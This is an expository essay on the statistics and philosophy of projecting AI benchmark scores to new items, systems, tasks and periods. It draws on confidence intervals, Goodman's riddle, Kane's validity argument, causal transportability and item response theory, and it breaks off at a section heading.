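# When Benchmark Scores Support Predictions About New Tasks, Systems and Periods

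## What a benchmark score records

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers run AI systems on benchmarks to compare them and to track progress over time. The practice took hold in the late 1980s, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted to know whether the AI projects it paid for were making progress. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) recount how the agency turned from grand promises about machine intelligence to narrow problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for testing them. Benchmarks have since spread from engineering into sciences such as meteorology and structural biology, and technology executives now report their companies' scores to shareholders.

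### Items, scoring rule, conditions and system

An item is one question or task with its own score. GPQA Diamond, a widely used benchmark, has 198 items, all multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four possible answers each. It is about as simple as a benchmark gets, but the research organisation Epoch AI found in *Why benchmarking is hard* that popular software packages for running it differ in the instructions they put before the question and in the default temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

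The scoring rule turns an answer into a number. A language model writes text, so even for a multiple-choice question, a program has to find the answer in that text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated one set of answers to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems and scored it with three different extraction programs. Measured accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

Test conditions can matter even more. In another of Verma's experiments, the model, problems, prompts and scoring rule stayed the same, and only the maximum answer length changed. The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but 0.08% with a limit of eight, which cut off every answer. This is an extreme case, and a careful evaluator would catch it by counting the truncated answers, but no one could identify the cause from the score alone.

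On tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software, a score reflects both the model and its harness, the surrounding program that supplies the model's instructions and tools, feeds back the results and trims the conversation when it grows too long. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro under one harness and 55.4% under another. They argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. In a regression across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the spread between models was about five times the spread between harnesses. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues' claim does not cover pools in which some models are far stronger than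 others. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between harnesses for each of nine models and a much larger gap for a tenth.

Some of the gap between a model's scores in different harnesses may be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) proposes estimating the noise by rerunning the same model in the same harness, with nothing changed, and seeing how far the score moves. However much the harness contributes, the score describes the whole system, meaning a particular model version with its settings, prompts and tools, and any human review that is part of the system.

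### Aggregate scores and capability profiles

Most systems have scores on several benchmarks. The table gives invented figures for three systems, as percentages of items answered correctly.

| System | Coding | Mathematics | Contract law | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 84 | 62 | 70 | 74 |
| B | 68 | 70 | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 55 | 67 | 60 |

The four scores in a row make up a system's capability profile. The mean in the last column is an aggregate score, one number that summarises results over many items or benchmarks. The 80% for coding is also an aggregate, over the items in that benchmark. A and B have quite different profiles but the same mean, so a law firm that looked only at the mean would have no reason to prefer B.

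The tie between A and B depends on how their scores are combined. If coding counts twice, A leads by 75.2 to 72.8. If the contract law items are multiple choice with four options, blind guessing earns 25%. For its index of general capability, Epoch AI rescales scores of this kind so that guessing counts as zero. The same correction would turn A's 62 into 49 and B's 80 into 73, putting B ahead by 72.3 to 70.8. Epoch AI also takes each model's best result over different settings and corrects for benchmarks known to contain faulty items (in the first version of one mathematics benchmark, 43% of the items in the main tiers were faulty). These choices are reasonable, but the right one depends on the purpose. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends mean accuracy for typical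 performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

### From tested items to further items

A benchmark score records only how a particular system did on a particular set of items on one occasion. Almost everyone who uses a score wants to know more than that. The smallest inference beyond the record is about how the system would do on more items of the same kind.

Write $x_i$ for a question, $y_i$ for its correct answer and $f(x_i)$ for the system's answer. Let $\ell$ be the scoring rule, here 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical error is the average over the $n$ tested items:

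$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The expected error is the average over the whole source of items from which the tested ones came:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can observe the expected error, because the source is larger than any test. But each tested item is a random draw from the source, so its error has mean $R(f)$, and so does the average of $n$ such errors. If the draws are independent, the variance of that average is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single item's error. As $n$ grows, the variance shrinks towards zero and the empirical error approaches the expected error. Accuracy is one minus error under this scoring rule, so the argument also applies to leaderboard percentages.

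Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions for the argument. The items must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

A model that has seen the answers in training violates independence. It may do very well on the tested items and no better than before on fresh ones. Evaluators call this contamination, and it is hard to rule out. Moritz Hardt observes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that statistical theory called for locking test sets in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet, where today's models get their training data. One remedy is to keep test data secret. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot reach, according to PYMNTS's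 *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Independence can also fail without any leak. If a developer tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, the choice depends on the test items, and the winning score partly reflects luck on those items. This does not always invalidate the inference, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, but it can widen the margin of error considerably. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a defence in which developers query the test set only through an algorithm that limits how much its output can depend on any single item.

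The requirement that all items come from one distribution is even harder to check, because no direct test of it exists. It serves mostly as a guide to collecting items, and a case from image recognition suggests how hard it is to meet. A team led by Benjamin Recht rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as it could. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how it had collected the images. Years of tuning to the old test set would not explain why the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models. Since such a careful attempt to draw items the same way can fail, the assumption that items were drawn the same way deserves some suspicion on other benchmarks too.

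### How many items are enough

The third condition, at least, comes with arithmetic. Suppose a system answers 80% of 400 independent items correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical distance between such a score and the true average over the source, as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the observed accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 76% to 84%. If evaluators drew 400 new items again and again and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the expected accuracy. The distance between an observed score and the expected one that comes purely from which items happened to be in the test is sampling error. It falls slowly, and halving the interval takes four times as many items.

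GPQA Diamond has 198 items, so by the formula above, a single run scoring 77% has an interval of about six points each way. Epoch AI ran one model on it with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Related items widen the interval. Suppose the 400 items are four questions on each of 100 passages, and a system gets all four right or all four wrong depending on whether it understands the passage. Then the test contains only 100 independent observations, and the interval widens to roughly 72% to 88%. Real benchmarks fall between this case and full independence. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was just over three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

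The standard error formula is unreliable for short tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a system gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

The discussion so far treats the items as a sample. Someone who cares only about those particular 400 items faces less uncertainty, because only the variation between runs remains. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but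 not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out. A leaderboard gives one number, with no indication of which of the two it estimates.

### Correlation, logits and out-of-sample tests

Three statistical tools come up constantly in arguments about what scores predict.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly aligned). Rank correlation does the same for orderings. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across the benchmarks it tracks, with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. Such figures depend heavily on which systems are in the pool. In the invented table, coding and contract law have a rank correlation of 0.5. Without system C, which is last on everything, the correlation drops to −1 because A and B come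 in opposite orders. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, since a pool that ranges from very old models to very new ones will produce high correlations on almost any pair of benchmarks.

Percentages stop at 0 and 100, but a straight line fitted to raw scores will eventually predict something impossible, such as 110%. The logit transform replaces a proportion $p$ with $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of the odds of success, so that forecasts converted back to percentages stay between 0 and 100. A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 1.4, and 99% becomes about 4.6. A ten-point gain is therefore larger in logits near the top of the scale (2.5 from 89% to 99%) than in the middle (0.4 from 50% to 60%), which fits the intuition that the last few errors are harder to remove.

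An out-of-sample test checks predictions on cases that were not used to fit the predictor. This is necessary because a sufficiently flexible formula can reproduce the data it was fitted to, including the noise. For benchmarks, the International Network's guidance recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one group of items, typically 70% to 80% of them, and compute the reported score on a separate group that they have not looked at. The data held back should match the kind of prediction being tested. Held-back items test predictions about new items, but predictions about new systems require held-back systems, and forecasts require later results.

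### Three uses and three directions

Suppose system A's 80% came from a benchmark of 400 short programming problems, and a software company is looking at the score.

An engineer at the company uses the score to measure an underlying ability, taking it to mean that A is good at programming, and better than B. A manager uses it to predict that the company will have to undo no more than one in ten of the changes A writes for it next quarter, an outcome someone can count when the quarter is over. A director uses it to decide that A may alter the company's code without a human check. Decisions of this sort are common. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* notes that developers and regulators use evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and adopters use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks. A score can support one of these three uses without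 supporting the others. A may well be the better programmer and still break the company's code too often, and even an exactly correct prediction does not settle how many broken changes the company can accept.

Each of the three people also makes a claim that goes beyond the benchmark in up to three ways. The claim extends to new tasks, because the company's code is large, old and poorly documented, while the test problems were short and self-contained. It extends to another system, because the company will run A inside its own harness or replace it with the next version when that comes out. It extends to a later period, because next quarter's requests may differ from last quarter's. The interval of 76% to 84% covers only the chance variation from drawing different short programming problems from the same source and giving them to the same system under the same conditions. Claims that go further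 need another kind of evidence.

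## What it takes to extend a result to unobserved cases

The manager has not seen any of the changes system A will make next quarter, so expecting to undo at most one in ten of them is a projection. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, defines a projection as a step that extends an interpretation, a prediction or an explanation from specified observations to cases nobody has observed. The observed cases are its source and the unobserved ones are its target.

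Whether a projection is justified depends on its target and its intended use, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark predictive in general. The same score may be good evidence about more questions from the same template but poor evidence about open-ended professional work. Although support comes in degrees, Reynolds advises against rating projections on a single scale and prefers to record each one as supported, defeated by specified evidence, or unresolved because the evidence is missing or too imprecise.

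### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that a perfect fit to past observations does not settle what to expect next. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But an emerald first examined after *t* will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

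Nobody expects a blue emerald. The hard part is to say why not, because the observations cannot be the reason. Let $E$ be the record of emeralds so far, $G$ the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and $H$ the hypothesis that all are grue. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid H)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(H)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(H)}$$

since each hypothesis makes the record equally likely. Examining another million emeralds before *t* would leave the ratio where it started. It is tempting to reject "grue" because its definition mentions a time, but Goodman had a reply. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before *t* that are blue and to other things that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a time.

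Benchmarks raise the same problem. Suppose a system answers 90% of a set of legal questions correctly, and each question comes with the statutes and cases needed to answer it. The result fits the descriptions "good at legal reasoning", "good at legal questions with the text supplied" and, as Reynolds points out, "good at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three lead to the same predictions for the test questions, but to different ones when a lawyer asks for a memo and the system has to find the current law itself. A thousand more questions of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't help us choose between the descriptions.

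Adding subjects to the benchmark does not necessarily help either. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general capability, or it may depend on features that all four tests share, such as short tasks, familiar formats and inputs that never change. Unlike the claim that emeralds are grue, which no one seriously believes, the narrower description of a benchmark result is often true.

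### Entrenchment and causal structure

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue". People have long projected "green" from things they have seen to things they have not, and have almost never done so with "grue". When two predicates fit the evidence equally well, Goodman favoured the one with the better record of past projection. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (online 2022) argues that this does not solve the riddle. An obvious worry is that this record describes human habits, and it is unclear why those habits should be a guide to the colour of emeralds.

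Entrenchment is a risky guide to benchmarks. "Good at legal reasoning" is an entrenched description, but its record of successful predictions comes from law students and lawyers. A person who handles exam questions well has usually also learned to look up a case, because law schools teach both. Nothing comparable ensures that a language model with one skill has the other, so the entrenched description may be less reliable for models than a less familiar one.

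Another approach, which Reynolds connects with the philosophers Richard Boyd and Muhammad Ali Khalidi, relies on background theory and causal structure. Emeralds are green because they contain traces of chromium or vanadium, and the date someone first looks at a crystal does not change its chemistry. Likewise, if a model answers legal questions correctly by reading the supplied passages closely, we would expect it to do similarly well on other tasks that supply passages, but would have no particular reason to expect this on tasks that don't.

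This seems to me a better form of answer, but it needs detailed knowledge of what produces a model's correct answers, which evaluators seldom have. That knowledge also comes from earlier inductions, so a sceptic can raise the same riddle again about chromium. Still, an evaluator can investigate causes without examining the model's internals, by removing the supplied text, providing a search tool and checking whether the score drops. Reynolds requires only that evaluators state which description they are projecting, so that others can test it, and does not require any single criterion for choosing between rival descriptions.

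### Five fields for source and target

Reynolds makes such a statement precise by describing both the source and the target of a projection with five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. The population is a rule for which cases to include, not just a label or a list. The period includes the system's version as well as the dates.

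Reynolds's main example is an invented group of employment lawyers in Ontario. The group is considering a product built on a model whose developer reports a high legal-reasoning score. The product would search the group's legal database and draft one-page memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. A lawyer would check every memo line by line.

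| Field | Source: the developer's benchmark | Target: the firm's memos |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One build of the model | The model with its database index, search settings, prompts, drafting template, citation checker and a lawyer's review |
| Population | Held-out questions written to fixed templates | Requests in English about Ontario law that give the relevant facts and ask one of the two questions |
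| Conditions | A set prompt and scorer, with legal materials supplied | The firm's own database and written review instructions |
| Outcome | The answer matches a reference answer | A substantive defect remains in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the evaluation | The next six months |

All five fields change, although someone could describe both columns as "AI on legal tasks". Other projections change fewer fields. If the developer predicts how the same build will do on further questions from the same templates, under the same conditions and at the same time, no field changes and the sampling statistics of the previous section are enough. If the firm already has good results for its memos and the vendor then replaces the model, the object and the period change, while the other three fields can stay the same. Comparing the fields shows which differences need evidence, but not how much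 each difference matters.

An ability such as legal reasoning cannot go in the target column because it has no sampled cases, conditions or countable outcome. Anyone who infers an ability from a score, and good memos from that ability, still has to say which observable relationship connects the score to the quality of the memos.

### Defeaters and evidence against them

A defeater is a difference between source and target that could make the projection false. For the Ontario memos, possible defeaters include having to search for the law, irrelevant cases among the search results, an updated database and a change in the instructions to reviewers. The memos will also have the firm's letterhead, but nobody expects that difference to matter. We use background knowledge to tell which differences could matter, and records of past failures are especially useful. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Varun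 Magesh and colleagues of commercial legal research tools, which vendors had advertised as free of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) because the tools draw on trusted databases. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. This result gives the firm a plausible defeater and a type of error to count, though it doesn't estimate the defect rate in Ontario.

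Besides background knowledge, Reynolds lists three kinds of evidence. An evaluator can sample cases from the target, deliberately vary a suspected defeater while holding other things fixed, or repeat the study at a new level, such as another site or family of systems. In an imagined study, the Ontario firm combines the first two. It takes 200 later requests of each type and has the product draft two memos for each, one as usual and one with similar-looking but legally irrelevant cases placed near the top of the search results. Lawyers review the drafts, and separate scorers count the defects that remain.

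Before looking at any results, the firm sets a maximum tolerable defect rate of 3%. It will treat a claim as supported if the upper 95% confidence bound is below 3% and every citation in the final memos leads to a source, and as defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or any citation does not lead to a source. In the constructed results, one of 200 termination-clause memos is defective under ordinary search. The upper bound is 2.35%, which supports the claim. With the irrelevant cases added, two of 200 are defective and the upper bound is 3.11%, so that claim is unresolved, even though the observed rate is only 1%. The firm could collect more test cases, but pooling the two conditions would not show that irrelevant cases do no harm. For memos on reasonable notice, 18 of 200 are defective under ordinary search and the lower bound is 5.90%, which defeats the claim.

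The benchmark played almost no part in this study, an approach some philosophers would favour. *Against external validity* (Reiss, 2019) argues that framing the problem as external validity (whether a finding holds outside the study that produced it) encourages poor reasoning about evidence, and that investigators do better to reason about the target system itself. This is hard to dispute when a firm can examine its own memos. But a firm choosing among thirty products may be unable to run such a study on each, and nobody can sample next year's requests. People will keep making projections from benchmarks in those cases, so the practical issue is how to make them well.

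### Kane's argument-based account

Educational testing had this problem long before AI did, because an examination score is supposed to indicate how someone will perform outside the examination room. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives an argument-based account in which validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of the scores, not to the test alone. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, summarises validation as two steps. The first is to specify the claims that the interpretation and use involve, and Kane calls the result the interpretation/use argument. The second is to evaluate those claims, and Kane calls the result the validity argument.

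The argument usually consists of four inferences, which Kane calls scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on assessment in simulation-based training, defines the first three in terms that apply easily to a trainee surgeon on a simulator. Scoring assumes that the rating captures the important aspects of what the trainee did, and the evidence includes how the examiners selected and trained the raters. Generalisation assumes that the total score reflects performance across everything the test is meant to cover, and the evidence is which cases were chosen, how many there were, and how well raters agree. Extrapolation assumes that the score reflects performance in real life, which depends partly on how authentic the simulation is. The decision might be to let the trainee operate.

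Evidence for one inference does little to support the others. Even if raters agreed perfectly, people who do well on the simulator might not do well with patients. Kane compares the argument to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so the most useful research is often on the inference that has received the least attention.

Kane's account locates validity in the argument, while the rival correspondence account treats it as a feature of the instrument or its results. On the correspondence account, a thermometer is valid because temperature causes its reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary because the correspondence account explains what validity is and Kane's explains how someone could establish it.

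An argument needs more evidence the further its conclusion goes beyond what was tested. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two conclusions about a hypothetical system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems: that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The paper considers the first a fairly small step on the grounds that olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. In fact, they traditionally stay within school-level algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The first conclusion may still be true, and is certainly the more modest of the two, but the example shows how easily an assumption about overlap can go unchecked when the step looks small.

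### From a benchmark score to a claim about a task

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's account to machine learning. They write the general form of an inference as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the benchmark measurements of a set of models $F$, $A$ for the additional assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion. The measurements and the assumptions together should imply the conclusion. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions, which gives a ladder whose first three steps are these:

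| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The score also holds, on average, for further items from the same source | The three from the previous section: independence from the model, independent draws from one distribution, enough items |
| Extrapolation | The score also holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
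| Conceptualisation | The score also holds for the task as such | The questions capture the essentials of the task, the data represent its range of cases, and the metric reflects success at it |

Machine learning researchers have often taken extrapolation for granted. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* observes that people expect a model that does well on one dataset for a task to do well on others for the same task, and that new methods often disappoint them. Researchers can check this by running the model on those other datasets. Conceptualisation depends more on argument. Even if a system did equally well on ten legal benchmarks that supply the text with each question, someone would still have to judge whether such questions capture what is essential to legal research. For the Ontario firm, they plainly do not. Kane treats extrapolation and conceptualisation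 as one step, but separating them is useful because agreement among ten benchmarks can hide an omission that they all share.

The conditions in the table are sufficient, but weaker ones may be enough. A weaker version of an inference can also hold when the original does not. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka drop the claim that scores carry over to other image benchmarks but keep the claim that rankings do.

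The other case study, a sociology benchmark called the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, shows how far people may want to extend a result. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades and whether their household suffered material hardship, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a job loss. It was natural to ask whether life outcomes are simply unpredictable.

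The generalisation step is well supported, because the organisers scored the models on a wave of the survey that was not yet public. Extrapolation is less well supported, because although most other studies also found low predictability, one reached 0.53 on the same scale for the hourly wages of people in their forties. Conceptualisation is also open to question, because the families in the survey were poorer than the US population, adolescence is a volatile time, and "life outcomes" covers very different things.

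The conclusion also requires inferring how well any model could do from how well these models did. That inference needs a diverse enough set of models, enough data and measurements of the relevant features. The survey had 12,942 features, about three for every family. Later interviews with 40 of the families found causes that the survey had missed. For example, one girl who got better grades than the models had predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor overall, though often better than chance, especially for young and marginalised people.

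Their procedure makes this kind of narrowing routine. An evaluator defines the inference, specifies its conditions, gathers evidence for and against them, and then limits the inference to what the evidence supports, repeating the steps if necessary. Decisions based on a score require additional conditions, including one about fairness to subgroups.

### When the claim is causal

The Ontario firm might ask how many of its reviewed memos will have defects, or whether adopting the product will reduce defects. The second question is causal. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when a causal effect measured by experiment in one population can be carried over to another where only observation is possible. They call this transportability.

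In their opening example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. Write $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ for the probability of outcome $y$ among people of age $z$ in Los Angeles when the experimenters set the treatment to $x$. An asterisk marks New York. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

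$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The researchers weight the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points among younger people and by 5 among older people. In a city with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 12.5 points. In a city where 80% are older, it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points.

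The formula can fail if the researchers have not recorded age and instead use a stand-in such as language proficiency, which is correlated with age but does not affect recovery. If proficiency differs between the cities only because New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result carries over without adjustment, but not if the ages differ. Researchers cannot tell from the recorded data which is the case, so they need to know what caused the difference to choose the right formula. The same problem could arise with a label such as "routine request" if one law office applies it to simpler requests than another does.

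Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to record how two populations might differ. It is a drawing of causes and effects with a marker on every mechanism that might not be the same in both. They assume that unmarked mechanisms are the same. An effect is transportable from the source population, where the experiment was run, to the target population if the source's experimental and observational data, together with the target's observational data, determine the effect's value in the target in every model that fits the diagram. If every mechanism is marked, the experiment provides no information about the target.

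In one of their examples, doctors may use cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease because it is quicker to measure and predicts the disease in a long trial. Drug companies then look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and it may no longer predict heart disease as it did before. The same can happen with a benchmark score, which is also a surrogate that developers work hard to raise.

Unlike a list of defeaters, the theory gives conditions under which someone may extend a result. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that writing on external validity consists mostly of threats, because researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A selection diagram makes the assumptions explicit. However, it requires more causal knowledge than most evaluators have, and it applies to causal effects, whereas many projections from benchmarks are plain predictions. For causal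 claims, Reynolds still defers to this theory and does not accept general evidence of robustness as a substitute.

### Three objections

No one can list every defeater. Reynolds concedes that observations do not determine the list and that the people who draw it up may overlook something important. But an incomplete list matters less when someone can sample the target. If the Ontario firm takes a random sample of its own requests, the sample already includes every way in which they differ from benchmark questions, whether or not anyone has thought of it. An incomplete list does the most harm when no one can sample the target, as with later periods and systems that do not exist yet. In those cases, the honest course is to claim less and to say in advance which changes would reopen the question.

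A second objection is that an evaluator can make any failing claim pass by narrowing it enough. This danger is real. Suppose 5% of a product's memos are defective, whatever their subject, and the firm checks 20 memos in each of ten categories. The chance that a given category shows no defects is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the firm should expect three or four of the ten to show none. If it then limited its claim to those categories, it would have selected them by luck.

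Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing a claim in response to evidence, and forbidding it would be strange. But a narrower claim suggested by the data needs to be tested on new data, unless the evaluator specified it beforehand as a fallback. Reynolds relies on advance declaration and independent scrutiny, and admits that they limit the problem without removing it. A claim can also become too narrow to be useful to the firm.

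The last objection, that the procedure adds nothing to Kane's work, is largely right in theory. Reynolds agrees that a fully specified argument of Kane's kind would already include every assumption about how source and target differ. But Reynolds replies that Kane's weakest-link principle applies only when the inferences already form a chain, whereas in AI a developer runs one study, a customer runs another, and someone later cites both as if the first led to the second. Reynolds argues that filling in five fields for each study is a quick way to check whether it does. The usefulness of this check is still untested, since the Ontario results are constructed. Reynolds proposes a trial that would compare evaluators' decisions with and without the procedure.

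## Measuring an underlying ability

The engineer who saw system A score 80% on short programming problems concluded that A is good at programming. Programming skill is a latent ability, which people infer from a pattern of scores because they can't observe it directly. Psychologists call such a property a construct. A score measures an ability if differences in the score mostly reflect differences in the ability. Two equally able systems should then get the same score apart from chance, whoever built them, and a system should score higher if its ability improves.

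### The item response model

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations and questionnaires, puts this into an equation. In its most common form, the probability that a system answers an item correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty on the same scale, so a system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly. The item's discrimination, $a$, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

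On an item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1.5, a system with ability 1 has $a(\theta-b) = 0.75$ and answers correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.75})$, or about 68%. For a system with ability 0, the probability is about 32%. If the discrimination were only 0.3, the probabilities would be about 54% and 46%, and the answers would be weak evidence of which system is more able.

A simpler version gives all items the same discrimination. A more complex one adds a floor, $c$, for guessing, which makes the probability $c + (1-c)P$. For an item with four options, a floor of 25% raises the 68% above to 76%.

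Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations by finding the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers from many systems. The usual model assumes that only one ability matters and that, among systems of equal ability, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Questions about the same passage can easily violate the second assumption.

### The factor model and its scale

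Factor analysis usually starts from scores on whole tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the model for one factor as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $X_i$ is the score on test $i$ and $\xi$ is the factor, a statistical variable that accounts for the correlation among the scores. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test responds to the factor, $\alpha_i$ is the expected score when the factor is zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is peculiar to that test and occasion. With more than one factor, each test has a loading on each. An exploratory analysis lets the data set all the loadings. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers say in advance which tests belong to which factor and check whether the data fit.

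Neither model fixes a zero point or a unit. Suppose an analyst prefers a scale like that of IQ tests and replaces every ability $\theta$ with $100 + 15\theta$. If they convert the difficulties in the same way and divide the discriminations by 15, the predicted probabilities don't change. In the example, the ability becomes 115, the difficulty 107.5 and the discrimination 0.1, and the product is still 0.75. No data could favour one scale over the other, so analysts have to choose one, commonly by setting the average ability in the pool to 0 and the variance to 1.

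An ability of 0 on such a scale means average for the pool, and an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1. If the analyst adds fifty weak models and fits the scale again, every number changes even though the systems themselves are the same. Two analyses are comparable only if they share some items or systems. The scales for two abilities also don't share a unit. A unit of coding ability and a unit of translation ability each depend on how widely a particular pool of systems varies on a particular set of tests, and those spreads need not be equal.

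The same problem is harder to see in percentages. In the first section's invented table, system A scored 80 on coding and 62 on contract law, but the law test may have been harder. Averages can also weight subjects in ways nobody intended. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A plain average over questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though law is not obviously a better indicator of general intelligence.

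### Five kinds of evidence

Fitting an equation does not show what $\theta$ or $\xi$ represents. To interpret either as programming ability, an evaluator needs evidence about the content of the items, how systems answer them, the internal structure of the scores, how the scores relate to other measures, and whether the test works the same way for different groups.

Articles that introduce benchmarks often present no evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences, and only 53.4% presented any such evidence. Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon to be measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested.

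Content evidence concerns whether the items represent the whole ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that school pupils sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result is weak evidence of the ability to solve problems with awkward numbers.

Even when the items represent the ability well, systems may succeed or fail for another reason. In 21.1% of the benchmarks reviewed, answers must follow a specific output format, which can be difficult in itself. An evaluator can test formatting separately, or allow retries, to see how much of the failure formatting explains. A subtler problem is that poor reasoning can look like bias on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, the passage is that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that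 nobody can tell from the passage. A model that chooses John may be biased, or it may reason badly.

Internal structure is the pattern of correlations among items or tests. If a benchmark is meant to measure one ability, a single factor should account for most of the correlations among its items.

Psychologists distinguish two ways a test should relate to other measures, convergent validity and discriminant validity. For convergent validity, two mathematics benchmarks should produce similar rankings of models. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that these rankings should also be more similar to each other than to the ranking from a geography quiz, which is discriminant validity. If they aren't, the scores are no evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

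### Why reliability and a large factor are not enough

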